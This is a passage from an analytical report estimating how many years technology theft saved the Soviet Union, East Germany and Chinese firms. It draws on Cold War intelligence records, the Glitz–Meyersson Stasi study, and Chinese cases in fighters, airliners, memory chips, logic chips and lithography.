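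The gap seemed likely to widen again. The Office of the Secretary of Defense expected copying to become slower once engineers had to trace hundreds of thousands of connections on each chip. The CIA expected the American lead in every major computer technology to be one to three years longer by 1986. Roald Sagdeev, a former science adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, wrote in 1994 that the Soviets had trailed by 15 years in computers and microelectronics. The gap may not have tripled, because his figure and the earlier ones may measure different things, such as the chips in ordinary use and the first copies to leave a factory.

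### How the Soviets chose what to steal

The Military-Industrial Commission, known as the VPK, coordinated much of the collection of Western technology for Soviet weapons makers. Design bureaus in 12 industries asked it for specific foreign documents and equipment. The commission ranked the requests, set aside money for them, and assigned them to the KGB, military intelligence, the trade ministry or other agencies.

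The resulting lists were specific. One request to the KGB from the mid-1970s was for technical documents on particular models of the IBM 370. Others came with budgets of more than 50,000 roubles for papers on the American space shuttle's control system, and more than 200,000 for research on missile defence. In the early 1980s the commission issued over 3,500 requests a year, and collectors satisfied about a third of them. About 90 percent of the roughly 100,000 documents they gathered each year were unclassified.

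The KGB created a department for this work, Directorate T, in 1970. It had about 1,000 officers. Nearly 300 of them, known as Line X, worked abroad, usually posing as science attachés or trade officials. They also joined visiting delegations. During a tour of Boeing, a Soviet guest put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples, according to *The Farewell Dossier* by the White House official Gus Weiss.

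A separate programme supplied factories with production equipment in bulk, often through front companies. Richard Mueller, a West German trader, had more than 75 firms at one time. In 1983 he tried to send the Soviets seven of DEC's VAX computers, which they wanted for chip design, but Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment.

American officials had only suspected a campaign on this scale until 1981, when a KGB colonel, Vladimir Vetrov, began passing documents to French intelligence. Vetrov, whom the French code-named Farewell, was an engineer who evaluated the material Directorate T collected. He supplied about 4,000 KGB documents, including reports on what the Soviets had obtained and what they still wanted, and identified more than 200 Line X officers. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981. Western governments later expelled or exposed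 about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources, and Weiss writes that Line X's operations in Europe collapsed.

### The savings the Soviets claimed

In a public report of April 1982, the CIA said that legal and illegal purchases had enabled the Soviets to build a military microelectronics industry "in a short time". It added that East European countries could not have brought their computer industries to the level they had reached by then without illegal acquisitions (reprinted in Congressional Research Service, *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues*, 1982).

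In September 1985, the Office of the Secretary of Defense published an update with figures that Soviet ministries had reported to the VPK. The ministries claimed that stolen or purchased technology had saved 1.4 billion roubles in research costs between 1976 and 1980, and had shortened advanced projects by up to two years and early-stage projects by as much as five. William Bell, an American radar engineer who spied for Poland, received $110,000, and his documents reportedly advanced Soviet technology by about five years.

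Soviet managers had reasons to exaggerate savings: they wanted to look effective and to help justify their ministries' next requests. The Office of the Secretary of Defense acknowledged that managers tended to inflate the figures, but still thought the totals were conservative.

The published figures are hard to reconcile. The paper equates almost half a billion roubles of savings with more than 100,000 researcher-years of work, or less than 5,000 roubles per researcher-year. It also equates "millions" of roubles saved through scientific conferences with about 100 researcher-years, or at least 20,000 roubles per researcher-year. One of these conversions must be far off, unless the two kinds of research had very different costs.

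The claimed savings also leave out the cost of collection. In the late 1970s the VPK set aside about half a billion roubles a year for single pieces of equipment and documents. If collectors spent only a third of that, in line with the share of requests they satisfied, the purchases cost about 830 million roubles over five years, excluding spies' pay, which is more than half of the claimed savings.

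The claims about years saved concern research projects, not finished weapons. The Office of the Secretary of Defense found that the basic time the Soviets took to field advanced weapons "remains about the same". They used foreign technology to build more sophisticated weapons in that time. This could still count as catching up faster, because a more sophisticated radar that took the usual ten years with stolen documents might have taken 15 without them. But the evidence for how long such projects would have taken without the documents is mostly the judgement of the ministries that had asked for them.

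American officials too had a reason to favor large numbers, since the Reagan administration wanted tighter export controls. In a 1988 study, the Pentagon again warned that the Soviets were using bought and stolen technology to close the gap, but it rated the United States equal or superior in 25 of 31 major types of weapon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Closing Arms Technology Gap, U.S. Says*.

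### Did the CIA sabotage stolen technology?

The CIA learned from the Farewell documents what Line X was looking for. Weiss writes that in January 1982 he suggested to William Casey, the agency's director, that it supply altered versions of some of these items that would look genuine but fail later. He says that the CIA, the Pentagon and the FBI did this, and that altered chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory, and Soviet engineers fitted flawed turbines to a gas pipeline.

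William Safire, who had worked with Weiss in the Nixon administration, gave a more dramatic version in a 2004 column. He wrote that CIA computer sabotage had caused a huge explosion in Siberia, according to the Taipei Times (2004). Accounts usually place the explosion on a gas pipeline in 1982.

Weiss, who helped plan the operation, mentions the flawed turbines but no explosion. A blast in 1982 would also have required the CIA to prepare the faulty technology and get it to Soviet buyers, and the buyers to install it, all within months of Weiss's proposal. The journalist Alex French later investigated the pipeline story, which "gets murky on close examination", according to *The Secret History of Cold War* (2020). The explosion is too uncertain to use as evidence that sabotage set the Soviets back.

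Weiss expected the plan to work even if the KGB discovered it, because the Soviets would then distrust everything Line X had collected. They would have had to spend more time checking it, as Beria's laboratories did with the stolen bomb plans. But Weiss writes that the Soviets never detected the operation. If so, it gave them no new reason to distrust their genuine material, and any delay came from the faulty items.

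## How much did East Germany gain from the Stasi's industrial spying?

Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without spying, the ratio of East to West German total factor productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower. That difference equals about 11 years of East German productivity growth at the pace of the 1970s and 1980s, though East Germany still remained far behind West Germany. Their estimate uses a database of the information East German spies collected, which survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. This is better evidence than Soviet ministries' reports of their own savings from stolen technology, which the ministries had reasons to exaggerate.

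### The Stasi's technical branch

The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service as well as its secret police. By the end of 1988 the service's Sector for Science and Technology had about 260 full-time staff, according to Glitz and Meyersson. One department collected information on energy, biology and chemistry, another on electronics, and a third on machinery and embargoed goods. A fourth evaluated the information collected. State enterprises sent the Stasi lists of what they wanted, much as Soviet design bureaus sent theirs to the VPK.

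Most of the informants in the West were engineers or other employees with science degrees, often in middle-ranking jobs. Peter Köhler, for example, worked for Texas Instruments. The database lists 2,968 informants, and half sent four items or fewer. The most productive, code-named Froebel, worked at the East German embassy in Washington and sent 5,344. The yearly total from all informants began to rise in 1979 and peaked at 15,658 items in 1988.

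### How the study measured spying and productivity

Stasi evaluators gave each item a few keywords. Glitz and Meyersson took the 2,000 most common keywords and assigned them, where they could, to 16 industries. An item with the keywords "microelectronics", "crystal growing" and "chemistry" counted once for electronics and once for chemicals. They left out about a fifth of the items, such as one about excavators for open-pit mines, because none of their keywords fitted any of the industries. Two-thirds of the remaining 151,627 items concerned computers, electronics and office appliances.

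To measure productivity, Glitz and Meyersson assumed that each industry's output followed a standard formula:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, α is capital's share of output, and A is TFP. To find the growth in A, they took the growth in output per worker and subtracted α times the growth in capital per worker. If output per worker grew by 9 percent, capital per worker by 12 percent, and α was one-third, TFP grew by 5 percent.

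The output figures came from Gerhard Heske, who had converted East German statistics into 1995 euros. He could do this because many East German goods were priced in East German marks before the monetary union of July 1990 and in West German marks after it.

Glitz and Meyersson then estimated this equation for each industry over three-year periods:

change in ln(A_W / A_E) = ρ(S / Y) + ηP − θ ln(A_W / A_E) + industry effect + year effect + error

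- A_W / A_E is West German TFP divided by East German TFP. The left side is the change in its logarithm over the next three years.
- S / Y is the number of items the Stasi collected for the industry in the previous three years, per million euros of the industry's East German output.
- P is the difference between West and East German patent applications relative to output, which stands in for ordinary research.
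- The term with θ allows industries that start further behind to catch up faster.
- The industry effect covers lasting differences between industries, and the year effect covers events that affected all of them at once.

If spying helped East Germany, ρ should be negative, because more stolen information should narrow the gap. The estimate of ρ in the Glitz and Meyersson appendix is −0.052. Industries and periods typically differed by about 1.4 items per million euros of output, and an increase of that size narrowed the gap by about 7 percent over three years.

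### Did the spies follow growth or cause it?

The Stasi did not choose its targets at random. The equation's estimate of the gains from spying would be too high if the Stasi favoured industries that were about to grow anyway, and too low if it favoured industries that were about to fall behind.

Glitz and Meyersson dealt with this in two ways. First, they used the informants already active in 1970 to predict the flow of information. The Stasi had placed these people before it knew which industries would matter later, and it could rarely move them, because most had technical training and long careers in one company.

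Second, they used the loss of productive informants. An engineer who retires or changes jobs stops sending secrets, usually for reasons unrelated to his industry's prospects in East Germany. Both methods gave larger but less certain estimates of the effect than the main one.

| Version of the estimate | Effect of one more item per million euros of output | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, three-year periods | −0.052 | 0.01 |
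| Based on informants active in 1970 | −0.072 | 0.15 |
| Based on the loss of informants | −0.120 | 0.15 |
| One-year periods | −0.032 | 0.11 |
| Five-year periods | −0.034 | 0.30 |

The p-value is the chance of getting an estimate at least that far from zero if spying had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Only the main estimate meets that threshold. The estimated effect has the same sign in all five versions, but 16 industries are too few to measure its size precisely.

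In a June 2017 version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson also compared West Germany with 18 other developed countries that received none of the Stasi's information. If the Stasi had simply collected more wherever West German industry was about to surge, these countries should also have lost ground to West Germany in the industries the Stasi targeted most. They showed no clear sign of this.

The study measures spying in items of information per million euros of output, which could also bias the result. An industry having a bad year has low output, so its number of items per million euros goes up. It will probably also recover over the next three years, which would make useless information look valuable. The result held when Glitz and Meyersson divided by output from three years earlier or from 1970, but it was no longer statistically significant when they used items per worker or the total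 number of items.

### What East Germany gained

Glitz and Meyersson estimated the total gain by calculating how East German productivity would have developed if the country had received no stolen information from the start. They found that the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower without spying. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) reports the same result as a ratio about 15 percent higher with spying, and puts the gain at roughly 10 billion euros a year.

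Working papers from 2017 report smaller effects, between 6.3 and 10.3 percent, because they are based on earlier calculations. The June version, for example, assumed that capital had the same share of output in every industry.

A few items accounted for most of the gain. The Stasi began grading items in 1980 and gave only 2.8 percent of those it graded the top grade, "very valuable". In the June 2017 version, one more item with that grade narrowed the gap about 80 times as much as one more item of any kind. But the grades did not reliably predict how much an item would help. Items with the next grade down, "valuable", had no clear effect, while some with the lowest grades seemed to help.

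Stolen information also helped most where East Germany's productivity was already close to West Germany's. In the same version, each item had about 12 times as much effect where the productivity gap was smallest as where it was largest. Glitz and Meyersson think this is because engineers who were only slightly behind were better able to understand and use the information.

The Stasi's priorities did not match this pattern. Electronics was one of the four industries furthest behind West Germany, yet it received by far the most stolen information. The June 2017 estimates imply that spying made East German electronics 28 percent more productive in 1989 than it would otherwise have been. A report by the American think tank ITIF (2020) quotes 41 percent from another 2017 version of the estimates. The June calculation assumed that each piece of stolen information was equally useful whichever industry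 received it, so it probably overstates the gain in electronics.

### Less research at home

Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. In the published appendix, about seven extra pieces of information were associated with one fewer East German patent application. This suggests that enterprises did less research of their own when they could get the information from the Stasi.

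Patents are an imperfect measure of research, though. An enterprise that copies a West German machine may still need skilled engineers and laboratories, but it has little new to patent. Some of the fall in patenting may therefore reflect a change in the kind of work engineers did.

In the June 2017 version, the estimated gain from spying fell by about a quarter once the estimate allowed for the extra inventions that enterprises would have made without spies.

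The historian Kristie Macrakis goes further and argues that the whole effort failed because the secrecy of espionage clashed with the openness that science needs. The productivity figures do not support her overall, since they show a net gain despite the loss of research. She may still be right about the longer term, because after reunification in 1990 East German companies lost their supply of secrets and had to compete with Western companies that had been doing their own research for decades.

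### How many years was it worth?

A ratio 13.3 percent lower corresponds to a difference of ln(1/0.867), or about 0.143, in the logarithm of productivity. Dividing this difference by the yearly growth rate of productivity, which was below 2 percent in the 16 industries, converts it into years.

| Growth rate | Percent a year | Years of growth equal to the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Round figure | 2.0 | 7 |
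| East German average | 1.3 | 11 |
| West German average | 0.9 | 15 |
| East German average without the estimated effect of spying | 0.4 | 33 |

The simplest answer is 11 years, the East German average. Based on the West German average, East Germany's lag would have been about 15 years longer without spying. The averages come from the published appendix and give each industry equal weight.

The last row comes closest to this report's definition of time saved, because the independent baseline should exclude growth that the spies produced. Spread over the 17 years from 1972 to 1989, the gain of 0.143 comes to about 0.8 percent a year. Subtracting that from 1.3 percent leaves about 0.4 percent after rounding, and at that pace East Germany would have needed another 33 years to reach its actual 1989 level. That estimate is probably too long, because an industry further behind would have had more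 to catch up on and might have grown faster.

These figures describe a difference in level at one date. They don't mean that East Germany was 11 or 33 years closer to matching West Germany. In the June 2017 version, West German productivity was still almost three times East Germany's in 1989. Even if the gap had kept closing at its 1980s pace, East Germany would have needed about 70 more years to catch up.

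More spying at the same rate would not have changed this much. The published estimate of θ is 0.564, which means that when an industry pulled ahead of its usual position, it lost more than half of the gain within three years unless something renewed it. The average industry received 1.52 items per million euros of output in each three-year period. With a constant supply at that rate, the gain levels off at

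0.052 × 1.52 / 0.564 = 0.14

This is almost exactly the estimated gain in 1989, so East Germany was already getting nearly all the benefit a steady flow of secrets could provide. It needed new secrets just to maintain that benefit.

### The one-megabit chip

In the 1970s East Germany's leaders decided to make the country a world leader in computer technology. Its engineers had taken apart more than a dozen Western computers by 1970, and by 1973 the company Robotron was building 80 to 100 computers a year. Carl Zeiss Jena, an optics company that also worked on chips, became so close to the Stasi that it had a Stasi branch office on site. Between 1977 and 1989 the company received material worth more than 8 million West German marks.

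On 27 November 1986, Wolfgang Biermann of Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of the one-megabit chip, a memory chip that stores about a million bits. He wanted them in 1987. Glitz and Meyersson quote Macrakis's account of what arrived.

| Date | Delivery | Months after the request |
|---|---|---|
| 27 May 1988 | Information on making highly integrated circuits | 18 |
| 22 June 1988 | A memory chip | 19 |
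| 3 September 1988 | Technology for the one-megabit chip | 21 |

East German engineers produced their own one-megabit chip in 1988, so they must have done much of the design before these deliveries. The stolen material could still have helped them check their work or prepare for production. If they had waited for a sample before starting, procurement alone would have delayed them by 19 months.

A few working chips do little for an industry's productivity unless a factory can make them in volume at a reasonable cost. Over an average three-year period, total factor productivity in electronics as a whole grew by about 8 percent in West Germany and 5 percent in East Germany. East Germany thus kept falling further behind in the industry its spies targeted most heavily, although it would probably have fallen behind faster without the spying.

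The American Economic Association points out that East German production of microcomputers rose along with the number of Stasi items about the chip makers Intel and Zilog. The spying may have increased production, or a growing computer industry may have asked the Stasi for more information about chips.

### How far to trust the result

East Germany's statistical office was not independent of the ruling party, which treated statistics as a propaganda tool. But Heske worked mainly from confidential internal records, which officials had less reason to falsify than published figures. Errors in the level of output also matter less because the equation uses changes over time. The main estimate stayed between −0.042 and −0.054 under different assumptions about capital. New products are a harder problem because a statistician has to decide how much better a new computer is than the old model, and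 a mistake there would affect electronics more than industries such as textiles.

The Stasi's own figures are a stronger reason for caution. Horst Vogel, who headed its technical branch for many years, put the benefits at more than 1.5 billion East German marks a year by the end of the 1980s. Even at one West German mark to each East German mark, that is only about a tenth of the 10 billion euros that Glitz and Meyersson estimate, and spies usually have reason to exaggerate their value. Vogel may have counted only direct savings and left out later improvements, but Glitz and Meyersson's estimate may also include growth that spying did not cause.

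ITIF reports a return of more than 500 to one, based on gains of 5.8 billion euros from a programme that cost 11 million. The cost seems to cover only the intelligence service's operating budget. It leaves out what enterprises spent on turning the information into products, so the ratio greatly overstates the return.

The Western embargo probably made theft more valuable, because East German companies could not simply buy what they needed. To test this, Glitz and Meyersson compared industries with larger and smaller gaps in imports and found no clear difference in the effect of spying. But the embargo affected the whole economy, so comparing East German industries with each other cannot show how much spying would have helped a country that was free to buy machines and licences abroad.

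East Germany also had unusual advantages in spying. Its agents shared a language with their targets, and until 1961 they could cross into West Germany among large numbers of ordinary migrants. Some of its companies also shared origins with West German ones, as Carl Zeiss in Jena did with Carl Zeiss in Oberkochen. Engineers in Jena could therefore probably make better use of a stolen Zeiss document than engineers almost anywhere else. Glitz and Meyersson think their findings apply best to countries with strong central governments or under sanctions, and they name China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Such countries may have the same motives as East Germany, but few have had such easy access to a richer neighbour's companies.

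## How far has theft helped Chinese firms and weapons makers catch up?

It is harder to tell how much of their progress Chinese companies owe to theft than it is for East Germany, which spied while under an embargo. Chinese companies have spent most of the past 40 years buying foreign machines, licensing designs and working in joint ventures with Western firms. Stolen plans probably saved ChangXin, a maker of memory chips, several years. Theft saved the wind-turbine company Sinovel money but little or no time. Theft has not clearly given China a jet engine equal to the best American ones.

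The table dates each product from its entry into service or mass production.

| Product | Leader | Chinese counterpart | Lag | Lag for an earlier product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter aircraft | F-22, 2005 | J-20, 2017 | 12 years | About 25 years (F-16 and J-10) |
| Airliner | Airbus A320neo, 2016 | C919, 2023 | 7 years | – |
| Memory chips, 18 nanometres | Samsung, 2016 | ChangXin, 2023 | 7 years | – |
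| Logic chips, 7 nanometres | TSMC, 2018 | SMIC, 2022 | 4 years | 4 years (28 nanometres) |

### Stealth fighters

China's J-20 is a stealth fighter, shaped and coated to reflect little of an enemy's radar signal. According to *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019), Chinese hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and accessed about fifty terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also obtained an American F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia in 1999. James Anderson, a former Pentagon official, said that espionage had made the J-20 "more advanced than it otherwise would be", according to The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023). His statement is about the aircraft's quality, so we can't infer from it when China would have had a stealth fighter without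 spying.

A court case gives firmer evidence of theft, though mainly for a transport aircraft. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman living in Canada, pleaded guilty in California in 2016 to helping two hackers in China steal data on the C-17 transport and on American fighters. A judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison. China's own large transport, the Y-20, entered service in 2016, 21 years after the C-17.

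Gilli and Gilli argue that such thefts help less than they used to because weapons have become more complex. An imitator now needs more capacity of its own to make use of stolen technology, and more of the knowledge is tacit, which makes it hard to write down and copy. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 used 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 uses 5.6 million. Tolerances have also shrunk. Three screw heads that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft easier to detect by radar.

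They compare the J-20 with an earlier case of imitation. In 1906 the British navy commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship whose turbines and all-big-gun armament made every existing battleship obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships. Its naval chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, had obstructed research on turbines, and its shipyards kept drawing obsolete designs until late 1905, although they had known of the all-big-gun idea since 1903. Germany still copied the Dreadnought within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets, against 2.45 percent of British ones.

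China started work on its stealth fighter in the late 1990s and commissioned it in 2017. Gilli and Gilli judged the plane inferior to the F-22 in stealth, engines and probably electronics. They concluded that China had not closed the gap after 20 years, even with far more access to foreign secrets than Germany ever had.

This is good evidence that theft did not produce a quick copy, but it does not show that theft saved little time. The F-22 also took about 20 years from the start of the project to entry into service, and China's industry had built only Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s before it began. An unaided Chinese programme might have taken 25 or 30 years, in which case foreign help of all kinds saved five or ten. Some of that help was lawful. Russia licensed a fighter to China and trained Chinese engineers, and Israel supplied know-how on radar and fire control.

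Their estimate of China's cost advantage also needs correcting. They put it at 14 to 20 percent, but the prices they use, $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, give 16 to 30 percent.

The political scientist Robert Farley raised a different objection in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019). The Dreadnought combined existing technologies, whereas stealth depended on new research. Japan and the United States had also thought of an all-big-gun ship before Britain did. Farley thought precision-guided weapons were a fairer modern comparison, and China seems to have mastered those more easily than stealth. He added that the lawful arms trade may spread more technology than hacking does.

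Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that stealth had spread remarkably slowly even though much of the science was public. A Soviet physicist had explained how to reduce radar reflections in a 1962 journal article. Gilli and Gilli also argued that an almost perfect copy may be worth little in combat, because a small defect lets the enemy see the aircraft first. Farley's point still limits their conclusion, because if theft helps more with missiles than with stealth fighters, the J-20 does not represent Chinese weapons in general.

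### Chinese fighters and engines in 2026

The J-20 has improved a great deal since Gilli and Gilli wrote. China had about 50 in 2020 and was building 20 a year. According to RUSI's *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, by the air-power analyst Justin Bronk, it had about 300 in service by mid-2025 and was reportedly building 120 a year by the end of that year. The United States stopped making the F-22 after fewer than 200. Bronk describes the current version of the J-20, the J-20A, as technologically mature, and reports that two Chinese air-to-air missiles have a much longer range than their American and European equivalents.

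China has found it harder to catch up in jet engines. It spent about $22 billion between 2010 and 2015 developing its own combat aircraft engines. The WS-15, intended for the J-20 fighter, exploded during a ground test in 2015, and the first J-20s flew with Russian engines or an older Chinese engine, the WS-10. The WS-15 should let the J-20 fly faster than sound for long periods without burning extra fuel in its exhaust, as the F-22 has been able to do since 2005.

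A J-20 prototype reportedly flew with two WS-15 engines in 2023. Army Recognition's *China's J-20 stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines* describes a later photograph of what looks like a newly built J-20A with WS-15s. But Newdick (2026), in *China’s Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*, reports that the J-20As that rehearsed for the Zhuhai air show on 4 December 2026 still had WS-10s. It is unclear how many WS-15s are in service. Li (2026), in *China’s state media gives key details on China’s upgraded J-20A*, reports that a commentator on Chinese state television said the J-20's existing Chinese engines allow sustained supersonic flight. If the commentator is wrong, the lag in this capability could be as long as 21 years.

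Tacit knowledge may explain why Chinese engines have lagged behind Chinese airframes. An engine maker must learn to cast thousands of blades that last for years in gas hotter than their melting point, and it learns this largely by making blades and testing them until they fail.

### The C919 airliner

The C919 is China's competitor to the Airbus A320 and Boeing 737. In December 2009 its manufacturer, COMAC, chose the LEAP engine, made by a joint venture of the American company GE and the French company Safran. The hacking of engine companies began in January 2010, according to an American indictment of October 2018. The indictment charged ten people, including two Chinese intelligence officers and two employees at a French engine maker's office in Suzhou, with breaking into companies that designed or supplied a new airliner engine. According to the indictment, a Chinese state-owned company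 was developing a comparable engine at the time. The security firm CrowdStrike later connected the hacked companies to the C919's list of suppliers.

The ten have not stood trial, but another intelligence officer, Xu Yanjun, has. Belgian police arrested him in April 2018 after he had arranged to meet a GE engineer, and Belgium extradited him to the United States. A jury in Ohio convicted him in 2021 of trying to steal GE's method of making fan blades from composite materials, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

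The hacking did not keep the C919 on schedule. COMAC had planned a first flight in 2014 and deliveries in 2016, but the aircraft first flew in May 2017 and the first delivery to an airline came in December 2022. The C919 still uses imported LEAP engines, and Western companies or their Chinese joint ventures supply much of the rest, including flight controls, landing gear and cockpit electronics. In May 2025 the United States suspended exports of the engines for about five weeks, which threatened to stop production.

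Any time saved should therefore show up in the CJ-1000A, the Chinese engine meant to replace the LEAP. It was still being tested at the end of 2025, more than nine years after the LEAP entered service. The theft may have shortened its development, but no airline has yet benefited.

### Sinovel's wind turbines

Sinovel, China's largest maker of wind turbines in 2010, bought the electronics and software that controlled its turbines from an American company, AMSC. Among other things, the software kept a turbine running through a brief drop in the grid's voltage. In March 2011 Sinovel began refusing AMSC's shipments. It owed AMSC more than $100 million and had agreed to buy another $700 million of equipment.

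AMSC's engineers found out why a few months later, when they discovered a turbine in China running an unreleased version of their software. Sinovel had recruited Dejan Karabasevic, a Serbian engineer at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary, with a contract worth over a million dollars. He had downloaded the source code and adapted it for Sinovel's turbines. An Austrian court sent him to prison in 2011. In January 2018 a jury in Wisconsin convicted Sinovel, which later agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million.

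AMSC lost more than $1 billion in market value and almost 700 jobs because of the theft. The theft saved Sinovel little or no time, because Sinovel already had working turbines and a contract for the software, which it would otherwise have kept paying for. Sinovel also lost customers and money as the Chinese market slowed, and it left the Shanghai stock exchange in 2020.

### ChangXin's memory chips

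ChangXin (CXMT) makes DRAM, the fast memory a computer uses while it runs. In February 2016 Samsung became the first company to mass-produce DRAM at 18 nanometres, after five years of research that cost 1.6 trillion won (more than a billion dollars), according to *Ten ex-Samsung employees arrested for leaking 10nm-class memory tech to China* (Shaik, 2025). That August Jeon, a 28-year Samsung veteran whom the courts identify only by surname, joined ChangXin and helped present its executives with an investment plan for an 18-nanometre process.

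ChangXin wanted Samsung's process recipe plan, which lists about 600 manufacturing steps and the temperature, pressure and equipment for each. Jeon testified in August 2026 that the company had lacked basic laboratories at its founding and had never intended to do independent research, according to TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology*.

South Korean prosecutors charged ten people in December 2025 with leaking DRAM technology to China's ChangXin (CXMT), according to Reuters' *S. Korea Charges 10 with Leaking DRAM Technology to China's CXMT* (2025). They said a Samsung employee had copied the recipe by hand and ChangXin had used the notes to reconstruct the process. Reuters reported that ChangXin also obtained technology from another South Korean company, SK Hynix, through a supplier. All three companies declined to comment.

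ChangXin's engineers tested and adapted the process in the notes, and the company hired more Koreans to help, offering two to four times their previous pay, according to Financial News. At Jeon's appeal, the prosecution said that ChangXin's plan grew from 536 steps to 615 after a specialist in ion implantation, which adds impurities to silicon, joined the company. Jeon had told the trial court that former Samsung engineers could rebuild such a plan from memory, but on appeal he said he thought that was impossible.

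The Seoul High Court reduced Jeon's sentence from seven years to five on 22 October 2026. The judges said he had collected information on equipment but not worked directly on development, and that he was cooperating as a witness in another case (이, 2026, *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고*, ZDNet Korea). A colleague who had presented the investment plan with him received six years. In a case that did not involve ChangXin, the same court upheld an 18-month sentence for a former SK Hynix employee who leaked image-sensor secrets while looking for work at Chinese companies (Wang, 2026, *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets*).

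ChangXin began mass-producing 18-nanometre DRAM in 2023, the fourth company in the world to do so, according to DIGITIMES. This was about seven years after it hired its first Samsung recruits, longer than the five years Samsung had spent developing the process, so the theft may not have saved ChangXin five years. Much of the seven years must have gone into building factories and training staff, which ChangXin would have needed to do anyway.

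A better baseline would start from what ChangXin could have obtained lawfully. The company says it bought a large archive of documents from the remains of Qimonda, a German DRAM maker that went bankrupt in 2009. Qimonda's last designs were for about 46 nanometres. Samsung, which had a process of that generation in July 2009, took six and a half years to reach 18 nanometres. A new company without laboratories would surely have been slower, and would first have had to get the Qimonda process working. If ChangXin would have needed nine to twelve years in all, the stolen recipe saved it two to five years.

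The estimate is rough, and its end date is disputable. ChangXin announced a 19-nanometre chip in September 2019, only three and a half years after Samsung's 18-nanometre one. If that chip already used Samsung's recipe, the theft helped ChangXin before 2023, the date prosecutors give, and perhaps helped it more than that date implies.

Another Chinese DRAM company, Fujian Jinhua, did worse. It hired the Taiwanese chip maker UMC to develop its process, and UMC employees brought secrets from their former employer, the American company Micron. In October 2018 the United States barred American companies from supplying Jinhua. Foreign engineers left, and the factory stopped before it reached mass production. The secrets were of little use to Jinhua without the machines needed to apply them. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine, while a judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024.

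### SMIC and logic chips

SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, was selling chips within two years of its founding in 2000. The Taiwanese company TSMC sued it in 2003 for infringing patents and stealing trade secrets. TSMC said that SMIC had hired more than 100 of its employees and asked some of them to bring confidential information. SMIC settled in 2005 for $175 million. TSMC sued again the next year, and in November 2009 a California jury found that SMIC had misused 61 of the 65 trade secrets in dispute. SMIC then agreed to pay another $200 million and give TSMC about 8 percent of its shares.

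These secrets probably sped up SMIC's progress in its first few years, but the processes they covered were soon obsolete. SMIC was still about four years behind when it reached 28 nanometres in 2015 and 14 nanometres in 2019. For the 14-nanometre process, it relied on Liang Mong-song, a former TSMC research director who had also worked for Samsung. Liang wrote in 2020 that his team had covered five generations of technology in about three years, work that would normally take a decade or more. No court has found that he brought stolen documents to SMIC, so his role there is stronger evidence that hiring helped SMIC than that theft did.

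The gap has since widened. TSMC began mass production at 5 nanometres in 2020 and at 2 nanometres in late 2025. SMIC's best process at the end of 2025 was nominally close to 5 nanometres, but TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart, found that it fitted far fewer transistors into the same area than TSMC's 5-nanometre process. SMIC was therefore more than five years behind.

### A Chinese EUV machine

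SMIC's main handicap is that it cannot buy extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. A lithography machine prints circuit patterns on silicon with light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of tiny drops of molten tin a second, then guides the light to the silicon with extremely smooth mirrors. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and the Dutch government has never allowed it to ship one to China.

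In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV lithography machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. The team finished it in early 2025 by reverse-engineering ASML's machines, using some parts from older ones. The prototype filled most of a factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. The Chinese government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

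ASML had its first prototype in 2001, and chips made with its machines went on sale 18 years later, in 2019. The Chinese team hopes to do the same in three to five years. Theft doesn't account for all of the 13 to 15 years' difference, because any later team would have been spared some of the time ASML spent finding out whether EUV would work at all and waiting for suppliers to develop a strong enough light source. The Chinese engineers still have to match the mirrors made by the German company Zeiss, which may take longer than the rest of the machine. If they succeed in 2030, it will be 11 years after chips made with ASML's machines went on sale.

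### High-speed trains

China bought most of its high-speed rail technology. Chinese engineers had built their own train, the China Star, which reached 321 kilometres an hour in a 2002 test but proved unreliable. In 2004 the railway ministry invited foreign companies to bid for large orders on condition that they worked with a Chinese manufacturer and transferred their technology. Kawasaki of Japan, Alstom of France and Bombardier of Canada won the first contracts, and Siemens of Germany followed in 2005.

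Kawasaki's group sold China 60 trains. It delivered three complete and six as kits, and a factory in Qingdao built the other 51 with Japanese training. In August 2008 trains began running between Beijing and Tianjin at up to 350 kilometres an hour, faster than regular services in Japan. Chinese companies introduced a largely domestic design in 2017, and by the end of 2025 the country had about 50,000 kilometres of high-speed line.

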